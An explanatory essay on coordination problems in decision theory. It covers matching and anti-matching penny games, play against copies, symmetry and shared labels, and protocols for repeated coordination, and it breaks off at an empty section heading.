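# Coordination problems in decision theory: agreement, symmetry-breaking and focal points

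## Two coordination games and the question they raise

A coordination problem arises when several agents want the same result but get it only if their choices fit together. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road face one, as do two friends who have lost each other in a crowd. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, and to decision theory, which asks what a single agent ought to choose. When the economist Thomas Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, game theory centred on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. According to Janssen's *Focal Points* (1997), Schelling thought this a poor starting point for studying other kinds of games. Players with a common interest often need to be predictable, which a player in a contest tries to avoid.

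Coordinating usually means doing the same thing, like keeping to the same side of the road, but it can also mean doing different things. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms that hire from one pool of applicants, half of them highly productive. Each firm uses a program that screens either CVs or letters, and the two sources are equally informative. If the programs screen different sources, 73% of each firm's workforce is highly productive. If both screen the same source, their errors coincide and the figure falls to 69%. It doesn't matter which firm screens letters, as long as the other screens CVs.

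In a *matching game*, the players win if and only if they all choose the same option. In an *anti-matching game*, which has two players, they win if and only if they choose different options. The corresponding tasks are *agreement* (getting all agents to make the same choice) and *symmetry-breaking* (getting agents in the same position to make different choices). Other names are common. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Some coordination problems are harder than others*, use the terms "pure coordination games" and "anti-coordination games", and Ballestero and colleagues use "coordination" and "coordinated divergence".

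### The penny games

In the smallest coordination games, two players who cannot communicate each say "heads" or "tails". In the matching version, each player gets 1 if they say the same word and 0 otherwise. Each cell in the tables below gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

**Matching game**

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

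In the anti-matching version each wins 1 if the words differ.

**Anti-matching game**

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Such a table specifies a *game*, which consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and a *payoff* for each player at every combination of strategies. A *strategy* can be a plain choice, such as saying heads, or a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each choice. Game theorists normally also assume that the table is *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. These further layers of knowledge matter because what player 1 should say depends on what player 2 will say, which depends on what player 2 expects player 1 to say.

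A *best reply* is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the opponent does. The best reply to heads is heads in the matching game and tails in the anti-matching game. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player could gain by changing alone. Each game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In the matching game, both players say heads or both say tails. In the anti-matching game, one player says heads and the other says tails, and either player can be the one who says heads.

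Each game has a third equilibrium, in which both players say heads with probability 1/2. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, either word wins half the time, so every strategy is a best reply, including mixing evenly. Each player's expected payoff is 1/2, compared with 1 in the other two equilibria. The mixed equilibrium is also fragile, because if player 2 in the matching game leans even slightly towards heads, player 1 does best to say heads every time. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) classifies the mixed equilibrium of anti-coordination games as unstable and the other two as stable.

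One advantage of mixing evenly is that it requires no guess about the other player. Someone who tosses a fair coin wins either penny game with probability 1/2 whatever the other player does, so 1/2 is a natural baseline for both games.

### No conflict of interest

The players' payoffs are equal in every cell of both tables. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) uses the term *common-payoff* for games with this property, and it sets the penny games apart from several better-known games that involve coordination or copies:

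- In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.
- In Chicken two drivers head towards each other, and each would like to be the one who goes straight while the other swerves.
- In Battle of the Sexes two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the boxing match and the other the ballet.

Chicken resembles the anti-matching game because, as *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out, the players do opposite things in its two pure-strategy equilibria. Battle of the Sexes resembles the matching game. But in both Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, the players prefer different equilibria, so a failure to coordinate might come from bargaining rather than from difficulty in coordinating. Bargaining can't explain a failure in the penny games, because the players there don't disagree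 about which equilibrium they want.

Despite its name, the standard game called Matching Pennies is zero-sum, not a coordination game. As *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015) describes it, player 1 wins both pennies if they match and player 2 wins them if they don't, so one player wants agreement and the other wants difference.

### One table turned into the other

Swapping player 2's labels for heads and tails, while leaving player 1's unchanged, turns the matching game into the anti-matching game. The heads–heads outcome, which pays 1 to each player, becomes heads–tails, and the heads–tails outcome, which pays nothing, becomes heads–heads. Relabelling the other two outcomes the same way gives exactly the anti-matching table.

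The renaming changes nobody's options or payoffs. Both games have two equilibria with a payoff of 1 and one with a payoff of 1/2, and any statement about best replies in one game translates into a statement about the other. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* accordingly gives anti-coordination games the same properties as coordination games once player 2's strategies are renamed. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) uses such a renaming, with some rescaling of payoffs, to put every two-action game with two strict equilibria (ones where a player who switches alone is strictly worse off) into a single standard form. This includes hawk-dove, also called Chicken. Renaming removes the distinction between "do the same" and "do the opposite" while leaving the players' conflict of interest in place.

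*NfgTransformer* (2024) describes a neural network for analysing games, designed so that the order and names of the options don't affect the result. It encodes the options of the coordination game and the anti-coordination game identically. For each option, the encoding captures the fact that the opponent has one action that gives both players a high payoff and another that gives both a low one. This is true of heads and tails in both games. Giving the network names for the actions would be enough for it to tell the games apart.

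The equivalence holds only when there are two options. With three, the matching game has three winning combinations out of nine and the anti-matching game has six, and renaming the options doesn't change how many combinations win.

This equivalence also depends on there being only two players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and each is paid for every other player whose choice differs. At least two of them must choose the same side. If each is instead paid for every other player whose choice matches, all three can choose heads. So no renaming turns one game into the other. Deligkas and colleagues show that the two kinds of game also differ in difficulty on larger networks. A computer can efficiently find the choices that maximise total payoff when every linked pair plays a coordination game, but the same task for anti-coordination is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method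 that stays fast on all large cases. With two players and two options, the penny games differ only in what one player's options are called.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose each player now faces an exact *copy*, an agent with the same decision procedure and the same information. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013) makes this precise for agents that may use chance. The copies have the same rule for turning information into action, and the random noise each receives has the same distribution. They can still draw different random numbers, just as two fair coins can land differently.

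Whatever probability *p* one copy gives to saying heads, the other gives it too. If their random numbers are independent, both say heads with probability *p*² and both say tails with probability (1 − *p*)², so

P(match) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

P(differ) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The two probabilities sum to 1, and a little algebra brings out how they trade off:

P(match) = 1/2 + 2(*p* − 1/2)²

P(differ) = 1/2 − 2(*p* − 1/2)²

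Favouring either word makes the copies more likely to match and less likely to differ. At *p* = 0.9, they match 82% of the time and differ 18%. They are certain to match if they don't randomise (*p* = 0 or *p* = 1), but their chance of differing is at most 1/2, which it reaches at *p* = 1/2.

The ceiling exists only because both players must use the same *p*. If player 1 could use *p* and player 2 a different probability *q*, their answers would differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. This reaches 1 when one player always says heads and the other always says tails, which copies cannot do.

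A familiar result about teams is that members with a common goal normally don't need randomness, since some fixed assignment of actions is always at least as good. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) shows that this fails when all members must use the same strategy. In its example, two agents are penalised for taking the same action. Each has only two deterministic strategies, and if both use the same one, they act alike. Randomising lets them differ some of the time. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) makes the same point about the anti-matching penny game, which it calls the "XOR game".

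Randomness helps only if the copies draw their random numbers independently. If the copying also duplicates the random number generator and its starting state, both agents draw the same numbers and say the same word every time, whatever the value of *p*.

The best chance of winning therefore depends on who the other player is:

| Other player | Matching game | Anti-matching game |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger, both mixing evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 |
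| A copy with independent random numbers | 1 | 1/2 |
| A copy with the same random numbers | 1 | 0 |

We can see why by replacing the two copies with a single agent who answers the same question twice and, the second time, doesn't remember the first. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) argues that there is no sharp distinction between the two cases. The agent can easily give the same answer twice, but to give different answers it would have to know which time it was answering.

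More options soften the problem without removing it. Two players who mix uniformly over *n* options match with probability 1/*n*, as Janssen notes, and so they differ with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. Two copies naming letters of the English alphabet at random would differ 25 times out of 26. They still could not make sure of it, whereas copies can make sure of matching however many options there are. (In experiments, Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of language models beat pairs of people at matching but did worse than people at differing.)

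With more players, copies' best chance of reaching the best outcome can be so low that they do better to aim for a different one. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* gives an example with ten robots and three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. If all ten choose *a*, the reward is 1. If exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, the reward is slightly more than 1. Otherwise the reward is 0. Robots that could take different roles would go for the larger reward. If identical robots try for it, their best option is for each to choose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, but then exactly one chooses *b* only about 39% of the time. Their best common strategy is therefore for everyone to choose *a*.

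### The puzzle

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a short post by a writer who goes by Bunthut, turned the penny games into a puzzle about rationality. It is dated 9 April 2021 in the *Decision theory* index of LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the informal work on the subject. "Superrational" is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's word for an agent who assumes that equally rational agents in the same position will choose as it does. Hofstadter never published a full theory, but LessWrong identifies one principle in his examples, which is that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if it also controlled the other player's policy.

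Bunthut applies that reasoning to each game. In the matching game, the player knows that an exact copy will do whatever the player does, so a match is certain. The player picks heads for some trivial reason, such as its coming first in the alphabet, and wins. In the anti-matching game, the copy also makes the same choice, so any definite choice loses. The best remaining plan is to toss a coin and win half the time, but even that fails if the copies' coins always land alike. The anti-matching game is nevertheless the matching game with one player's options renamed.

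Bunthut accepts both pieces of reasoning and concludes that our expectations of rationality have to change. Classical game theory treats the names of options as irrelevant, but a superrational player wins one game and may be bound to lose another that differs only in those names. Bunthut thinks no future theory could repair this, because no theory will let a player win the anti-matching game against a perfect copy. The post also challenges the hope some people had that theories descended from Hofstadter's idea would give game theory tidier solutions than the classical approach does.

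In the discussion under the post, Adam Shimi, whose background is in distributed computing (the study of how separate processes work together), objected to treating the two penny games as one problem, because agreement and symmetry-breaking are fundamentally different problems in that field. Bunthut replied, in *All of Bunthut's Comments + Replies*, that classically the labels make no difference. They disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should treat the games as one problem, and so have to explain why an agent can solve only one of them, or as two problems that happen to have the same payoff table.

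## Playing without shared names for the options

In the penny games, each player says a word that the other also knows, which helps them match. Suppose instead that two copies sit in separate rooms, each with an unmarked left button and an unmarked right button. Each button lights one of two lamps, and the copies win if they light the same lamp. Neither copy knows whether the two left buttons are wired to the same lamp, so they may still lose if both press left. The copies and the payoffs are the same as before, but the copies can no longer be sure of matching.

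The players here lack *shared labels*, which are names or visible features that all players see on the same options and know that the others see too. Bunthut's puzzle is about how much these labels should matter to a rational player, so it helps to know what players can achieve without them.

### When two options are interchangeable

The mathematician John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, gave the standard definition in 1951. A *symmetry* of a game is a renaming of options, players or both that leaves the payoffs as they were. Formally, it consists of a permutation σ of the players and, for each player *i*, a one-to-one map τ from *i*'s options to the options of player σ(*i*). For every player *i* and every combination of options *s*, it must satisfy

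*u*ᵢ(*s*) = *u*σ(ᵢ)(τ(*s*))

Here *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, and τ(*s*) is the combination you get by replacing each option in *s* with its image. Two options of one player are interchangeable if some symmetry maps one to the other while leaving that player in place. Two players are interchangeable if some symmetry maps one to the other.

Without shared labels, the matching game has four symmetries: leaving everything unchanged, exchanging heads and tails for both players, swapping the players, and doing both the exchange and the swap. Exchanging heads and tails for only one player is not a symmetry, because it turns winning outcomes into losing ones.

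Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, has a less obvious symmetry. One player wants the pennies to match and the other wants them to differ, but if they swap places and one of them also swaps the names of their two options, the payoff table is unchanged. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* writes this symmetry as a cycle in which player 1's "up" maps to player 2's "left", which maps to player 1's "down", which maps to player 2's "right", which maps back to "up". The roles of "matcher" and "mismatcher" therefore depend on how one player's options are paired with the other's.

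A symmetry has to hold for the whole game at once. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, illustrate this with a common-payoff game in which player 1 has three options and player 2 has two. Each cell gives the amount that both players receive:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 | 7 |
| Middle | 10 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 10 |

Players can tell Middle from Bottom without shared names, even though each yields 10 against one of player 2's options and nothing against the other. Swapping Middle and Bottom would preserve the game only if Left and Right were swapped too, but Left and Right differ in the top row. A player can therefore identify Middle as the option that does well against Left. This matters because the game has no equilibrium in which Middle and Bottom get the same probability.

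Definitions of symmetry that look equivalent can also lead to different advice. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics construct a game with six options per player in which comparing a player's options two at a time recommends play worth 1 to each player. But the symmetries of the whole game leave two of each player's options fixed, and one combination of these is worth 4.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later widened Nash's definition by allowing a renaming to also rescale players' payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics keep the narrower version. If one player can win 2 and the other only 1, the payoffs distinguish the players, and a theory of what players can tell apart should not discard that information.

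### Advice that does not depend on names

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics ask what a game theorist could tell a client who is about to play an unfamiliar game once. The theorist writes down a table, calling the client player 1 and the options A, B and so on. The other player may have hired a different theorist, who also calls their own client player 1 and may letter the options in another order. The two theorists therefore have no shared meaning for "choose A".

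A rule that depends only on the payoff table must give interchangeable options equal probabilities. Suppose A and B are interchangeable and the rule gives A probability 0.7 and B probability 0.3. Relabeling the options by a symmetry that exchanges A and B leaves the table unchanged, so the rule still gives 0.7 to the option labeled A. But that option was previously labeled B and got 0.3. The rule can't give the same option two different probabilities, so A and B must get the same one.

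Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics accordingly place three conditions on a recommendation, which covers both the client's own play and a prediction of everyone else's:

- It must be a Nash equilibrium, so that no client gains by ignoring the advice if the others follow theirs.
- It must give interchangeable options of a player the same probability. They connect this with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that nothing distinguishes.
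- It must give interchangeable players the same advice, because a theorist who can't tell which position the client occupies has to advise every position at once.

Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that meets all three conditions. A theorist can therefore always recommend such an equilibrium, though it may not be very good.

In the main example, four players sit around a table with four objects. Each picks an object, and if all four pick the same one, each player gets $12. Because nothing distinguishes the objects, the only permissible advice is to pick each with probability 1/4. All four players then pick the same object one time in 64. With two players, the same advice succeeds one time in four, so each player's expected payoff is $3.

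Now suppose that there are two players, and that one object, D, pays *x* dollars instead of 12 if both pick it. The payoff identifies D whatever anyone calls it, while A, B and C remain interchangeable. Three recommendations meet the conditions:

- Both players pick D, which is worth *x* to each.
- Both mix evenly over A, B and C. They match a third of the time, so this is worth 4.
- Both pick each of A, B and C with probability *p* and D with probability 1 − 3*p*. For this to be an equilibrium, all four objects must be equally good replies, so 12*p* = *x*(1 − 3*p*), which gives *p* = *x*/(12 + 3*x*). The expected payoff is 12*p*, or 4*x*/(4 + *x*), which is always less than either *x* or 4.

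Picking D is therefore best when *x* exceeds 4. If *x* is 10, players without shared labels should pick D even though the other three objects are worth 12 each, because picking one of those yields only 4 on average.

Taking a cent off one prize can almost quadruple what the players can expect. If *x* is exactly $12, they can expect $3, but if *x* is $11.99, they can both pick D and get $11.99. Real players probably couldn't rely on this, because a payoff identifies an option only if the players are sure that they see the same payoffs. *Computing Game Symmetries* discusses a version with colours, in which red pays 10 and the other three colours pay 11.9, 12 and 12.1. The colour that pays 12.1 is unique, but the paper cites an argument by the economist Eric van Damme that the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to choose red.

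Visible features can also identify an option. If all four objects pay 12 but one has an odd shape, both players can pick the odd one, even if they have never seen that shape before. If two objects are round and two are square, the shapes help only if the players agree on which shape to choose.

### The penny games with and without shared labels

Without shared labels, swapping heads and tails for both players is a symmetry of each penny game. The swap turns heads–heads into tails–tails in the matching game, and heads–tails into tails–heads in the anti-matching game. A player must therefore give both options probability 1/2, and the players win half the time in either game. The two games are then the same, as Bunthut's argument assumes, and being a copy gives no advantage in either.

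Shared labels remove some of the symmetries. A renaming that respects the labels must map heads to heads and tails to tails, so it can only swap the players. In the matching game, this swap leaves heads–heads unchanged. "Both say heads" gives the two players the same advice and is an equilibrium, so it meets all three conditions, as does "both say tails". In the anti-matching game, the swap exchanges the two winning outcomes. Recommending heads–tails would give the players different advice when they have no way to tell which of them is which, so the even mix is the only recommendation left.

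| | Matching game | Anti-matching game |
|---|---|---|
| No shared labels | Even mix: win 1/2 | Even mix: win 1/2 |
| Shared labels | Both heads or both tails: win 1. Even mix: win 1/2 | Even mix: win 1/2 |

Labels on the options thus help with agreement but not with symmetry-breaking, which would require something that distinguishes the players, such as a message reading "you are player 1".

When players are interchangeable, Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics's definition has to specify which of player 1's options corresponds to which of player 2's. The payoffs in a two-option matching game don't determine this, because pairing heads with heads or heads with tails yields a symmetry that swaps the players. Allowing both pairings at once would make heads and tails interchangeable again, even if they had different labels, so the definition has to include a choice of pairing. The players face a matching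 game if the pairing joins options that win together, and an anti-matching game if it joins options that lose together. Bunthut is therefore right that the payoff table alone can't distinguish the two games, but adding a pairing does distinguish them, and shared labels supply that pairing.

Even in the matching game, labels don't determine which option to choose, since "both say heads" and "both say tails" are equally good. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics show that, in general, extra information can only remove symmetries, and with fewer symmetries to respect, the set of permissible recommendations grows or stays the same. Players then need a further rule for choosing among the recommendations. Copies can use any rule, such as the alphabetical order in Bunthut's example, but strangers need one that they have reason to think they share.

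### Games that players can only win or lose

The penny games are so symmetric that reasoning about their structure doesn't help the players, but in other games it can. In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) study *win-lose coordination games*, in which all players win or lose together, and ask which of these games players can be certain to win. The players know the game and know that everyone wants to win, but they cannot communicate and share no conventions.

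Players can sometimes coordinate by each following their own interest. In an example from Goranko and colleagues, based on characters from a Norwegian children's book, three robbers want to steal a cake. They can get in through the front door with a crowbar or through the dark basement with a lantern, and either way they need a ladder to reach the cake. Casper has the crowbar, Jesper the ladder and Jonathan the lantern. A constable scatters them before they have agreed on a plan. Casper is useful only at the front door, so going there is at least as good for him as going to the basement, whatever the others do. By the same reasoning, Jonathan should go to the basement. Jesper has no such reason to prefer either entrance, but he will find the right tool at whichever one he chooses.

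To study harder cases, Goranko and colleagues define a *protocol* as a rule that takes any game and any position in it and returns the options a player in that position may choose. A protocol is *structural* if renaming the options or players changes only the names in its recommendations. Without this restriction the problem would be trivial, because players could all list the options alphabetically and win every winnable game by choosing the first winning combination.

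Structural protocols can exploit symmetry by avoiding it. In the next table, 1 marks a win for both players and 0 a loss.

| | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B and C each win against two options, which might attract Player 1. But B and C are interchangeable, and so are W, X, Y and Z, so any structural reason for choosing one option applies equally to those interchangeable with it. Players who act on such reasons may end up at B and Y, and lose. Goranko and colleagues call this a *bad choice symmetry* and propose that rational players avoid options that generate one, which leaves A and V, a winning pair.

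In another game the trouble comes from the players' positions:

| | V | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B is player 1's only option that wins against two of player 2's options, and Y is player 2's only option that wins against two of player 1's. Swapping the players and suitably renaming the options therefore takes B to Y. If player 1 has a reason to choose B, player 2 has the same reason to choose Y, and the two options lose together. Similarly, C and D correspond to W and X, and pairing C or D with W or X also loses. This is a *bad player symmetry*. Avoiding it again leads both players to the winning pair, A and V. A player who follows this principle chooses only in ways that would succeed if both players reasoned the same way, which is close to how one would reason about a copy of oneself.

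The smallest nontrivial game that no structural protocol can solve has two options per player and two separate winning pairs. Both penny games have this form once the names are removed. Goranko and colleagues prove that no structural protocol can solve a game if each of its winning combinations involves a bad symmetry, whether through interchangeable options, interchangeable players or both. They also show that a single protocol solves all the other games. It encodes each game as strings of 0s and 1s, one for each ordering of the options and players, picks the string with the smallest numerical value, and reads off the first winning combination free of bad symmetries.

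There is thus a clear limit to what players without shared names could achieve in principle, but it is much less clear how close they would get to it by reason alone. Ignoring binary encodings isn't irrational, so the protocol that uses them is a convention, even though it can be stated without names. Goranko and colleagues give another example, the rule of always choosing options whose number of winning combinations is prime. This rule also depends only on the structure of the game, but rationality doesn't require players to follow it.

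More natural principles can conflict. Suppose A wins only with V, while B and C both win with W and with X. A player who wants to maximise the chance of winning against a random opponent chooses B or C, and two such players win for certain. A player who looks for the simplest or most distinctive solution chooses A, and two such players also win for certain. But if each player follows a different principle, they lose. So at least one of the two principles can't be a requirement of rationality, and Goranko and colleagues suggest that perhaps neither is. They found no clear boundary between "purely rational" principles and conventions, and note that Schelling had reached the same view. Their results suggest that a theory of rational choice may need more than the rule "ignore names", even for games in which the players don't need names.

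### The cost of finding symmetries

A player has to find a game's symmetries before respecting or avoiding them, and this can be hard in a large game. *Computing Game Symmetries* links the task to the well-known problem of deciding whether a network's points can be rearranged without changing which ones are connected. One can turn any network into a two-player game in which each player chooses a point and the payoffs depend only on whether the two choices are the same point, connected points or unconnected points. Renaming the options without changing the payoffs then amounts to rearranging the network without changing its connections. One can also translate games into networks, so deciding whether a game has any symmetry besides leaving everything unchanged is exactly as hard as the network problem. When the paper appeared in 2025, nobody knew how to solve that problem in time polynomial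 in the size of the network.

Finding all the symmetries of a game is difficult because players can have many options. If the number of options per player has a fixed limit, a computer can find them all in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, however many players there are.

The paper shows that, for games in general, finding an equilibrium that respects the symmetries is no harder in the worst case than finding an arbitrary equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, a computer can quickly find an equilibrium that respects every symmetry without working out what the symmetries are.

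In common-payoff games, the lack of shared names can make a good plan harder to compute as well as less rewarding. With shared names, players who can agree on a plan simply look for the largest entry in the payoff table. Without them, players have to adjust probabilities while giving interchangeable options equal shares. In the colour game with payoffs 12, 12, 12 and 10, this means maximising 10*r*² + 4(1 − *r*)², where *r* is the probability of red, which gives *r* = 1. In larger games, the expected payoff can have many local peaks. The paper proves that the search is as hard as a broad class of problems that people attack with gradient descent, a method that improves a solution by small steps, and that no essentially faster method exists unless one exists for the whole class.

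### How past play can supply names

Players who meet repeatedly can do better, because their past choices distinguish options that were interchangeable at the start. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyses players with identical preferences who repeatedly face the same coordination game. In this model, as *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) explains, players choose the best *attainable* strategy. An attainable strategy treats options alike until something distinguishes them, and players in undistinguished positions use the same strategy. In the first round, the players can therefore only randomise. Afterwards they can refer to "the option we both chose" or "the option neither of us has tried", which mean the same thing to both players.

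In the colour game, this removes the case for settling for red. *Computing Game Symmetries* describes a strategy that both players can follow without shared names. Each player first picks at random from the three colours that pay 12. If they match, they repeat that colour from then on. If they don't, each tosses a coin to decide whether to keep their colour or switch to the other player's last choice, repeating this until they match. Over many rounds, their average payoff approaches 12.

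Goyal and Janssen object to the step "if they match, repeat". Suppose there are two options and the players have just matched on heads. They will match again if both repeat heads or if both switch to tails. Haller and Crawford themselves mention that players could maintain coordination either by repeating or by alternating. Since the two plans are equally good, one player may expect a repeat while the other expects a switch, and they then fail to match.

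A longer run of successes doesn't remove the problem. A hundred rounds of heads fit both "always heads" and "heads for a hundred rounds, then tails". Goyal and Janssen call this the *projection problem*, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on why we extend some patterns into the future and not others. They trace it to a gap between two ideas of rationality. An individual player can pick a plan that would be best for both and do their part in it, but coordination follows only if there is a single best plan. Haller and Crawford instead assume that the players choose a best *pair* of strategies, which presupposes the coordination that the theory is meant to explain. Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational players can develop new conventions only if they already share some older ones.

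Janssen points out that the objection is much weaker with three options. After one success, there is one option that both players chose and two that neither chose. Nothing distinguishes the two unused options, so players who tried to switch might well pick different ones. Repeating the successful choice is the only plan that ensures they match again in the next round.

When there are only two options, a match on heads lets both players identify "the option we used" and "the other one". They now have shared labels and face a matching game in which "repeat" and "switch" replace heads and tails. Two copies of the same agent would solve this game at once, but two strangers must each find "repeat" the more natural choice and expect the other to find it so. Most people surely do, although the payoffs are the same if both switch.

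### Reaching the first match

*The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) shows how quickly two players can match for the first time when they choose among *m* initially indistinguishable options and see each other's choices after every round. Two rules are important for matching quickly.

Under *wait-or-move*, each player picks an option at random in the first round. If their picks differ, each player tosses a coin in every later round to choose between their own first pick and the other player's. The first round succeeds with probability 1/*m* and each later round with probability 1/2, so players who fail to match in the first round need two more rounds on average. The expected number of rounds is therefore 1/*m* + 3(1 − 1/*m*), or 3 − 2/*m*.

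Under *loop avoidance*, players avoid choices that might leave them in a position with the same symmetries as before. With three options, if the players choose differently in the first round, only one option remains that neither has tried, and both choose it in the second. The same idea extends to any odd number of options, because each failed round uses up two, so in the worst case the players eventually reach a single untouched option. With an even number, the options can run out in pairs without leaving a single one, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no rule can then guarantee success in any number of rounds.

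| Options | Lowest expected number of rounds | Rule that achieves it | Rounds needed to guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |
| 3 | 1⅔ | Loop avoidance | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | Infinitely many rules | No guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2⅓ | Loop avoidance | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |
| 7 | 2 5/7 | Wait-or-move | 4, with loop avoidance |

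Coordinating is therefore easier with three options than with two, although a random first guess is less likely to succeed. Players in the colour game who choose different colours in the first round could likewise both take the remaining colour that pays 12, instead of tossing coins.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm offer these results as a partial answer to Goyal and Janssen. They agree that players need a convention when several rules are equally good. But the rule with the lowest expected time is unique except when there are four options, so rational players arguably ought to adopt it. With seven options, however, players must also share an aim, because those who want the lowest expected time should follow a different rule from those who want a guarantee. More importantly, the game ends with the first match, and Goyal and Janssen's problem about repeating and switching arises only after that.

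With two options, a failed first round turns the matching game into an anti-matching game. Each player can now describe the options as "the one I took" and "the one you took", and they succeed only if one stays with their own choice and the other switches. Their chance of success can't be better than 1/2 per round. Kuusisto and Rönnholm compare this to two people who meet on a pavement and keep stepping into each other's way, and add that two computers running the same pseudorandom number generator might change places forever. Copies with the same random numbers are certain to win the matching game if they have shared labels, but without shared labels they can keep failing after a failed first round.

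### Repeating the anti-matching game

In a repeated anti-matching game with shared labels, past play can create a difference between the players, which the labels on the options could not. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, explain how this works when both players must use the same strategy, meaning the same rule for turning the history of play into an action. As long as the players have made the same choices, they have the same history and must randomise in the same way. Once one chooses heads and the other tails, both know who chose which, and the same rule can assign them different actions for the rest of the game. If they choose each option with equal probability, they take two rounds on average to choose differently, the same time that two players without shared labels need to match.

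The players then face Goyal and Janssen's problem again. After one says heads and the other says tails, they will differ in the next round if both repeat their words or both switch.

Kuzmics and colleagues study games with a conflict of interest, where the payoffs do affect whether players should repeat their actions or switch. In their two-player example, the players win only if they take different actions, and one action pays 2 while the other pays 1. If whoever first gets the 2 keeps it for good, each player has a strong incentive to hold out for it at the start, so the two take longer to differ. They do better under a rule that gives both about the same total. The simplest such rule is taking turns. The *Thue–Morse sequence* is more intricate, but it is the most efficient rule for all sufficiently patient players. In the limit of great patience, it amounts to giving the better action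 in each round to whoever has earned less so far. In the anti-matching penny game, both positions pay 1, so there is no inequality to correct and the payoffs favor neither "repeat" nor "switch".

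## Why best-reply reasoning does not pick the better of two equilibria

In the penny games, the payoffs don't favour one winning outcome over the other. When one outcome is slightly better for everybody, most people find the game easy, but standard game theory still can't explain why the better outcome is the rational one to aim for.

### The footballers

The economist Robert Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, describes two footballers on the same team. A has the ball and is about to be tackled. A can pass to the left or the right, and B can run to the left or the right to meet the pass. They have to act at the same moment, with no time to communicate. If both choose left, they have a 10% chance of scoring. If both choose right, the chance is 11%. Otherwise it is zero. Taking each percentage point as one unit of payoff gives this table:

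| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| A: left | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A: right | 0, 0 | 11, 11 |

This is a *Hi-Lo* game, a matching game in which matching on one option pays everyone more than matching on any other. The economist Michael Bacharach named it. The players don't need shared labels, because they can tell the options apart by their payoffs. Gold and Colman (2018) write in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that virtually everyone who plays Hi-Lo in experiments chooses the better option.

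Suppose A looks for a best reply, as game theory assumes. If A thinks B will go right with probability *q*, then going right is worth 11*q* and going left is worth 10(1 − *q*). Right is better only if *q* is above 10/21, or about 48%. So A has to work out how likely B is to go right, but B will go right only if B thinks A is likely enough to do so, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on without end.

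Common knowledge that both players are rational doesn't stop the regress. If each expects the other to go right, both go right and both expectations come true, and the same holds for left. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that no valid reasoning leads from the players' rationality, and their common knowledge of it, to the choice of right. Both players prefer the right–right outcome, but a best-reply reasoner can't infer from this what the other will do.

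Sugden imagines the team's coach raising the problem the day before a match. The coach says that both players should go right, because that gives the best chance of a goal. A agrees that it does, but points out that going right is a good move only if B goes right too, and the coach hasn't given either player a reason to go right. The coach is answering "What should we do?", while A is asking "What should I do, given what I expect B to do?"

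The problem arises whether or not the players are selfish. The payoffs would be the same if the players wanted a bonus for winning or if they cared only about the team. Gold and Colman show this by letting each player give weight λ to their own payoff and 1 − λ to the other player's. Since the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, the weighted payoff equals the original for any λ.

### Hodgson's argument against act-utilitarianism

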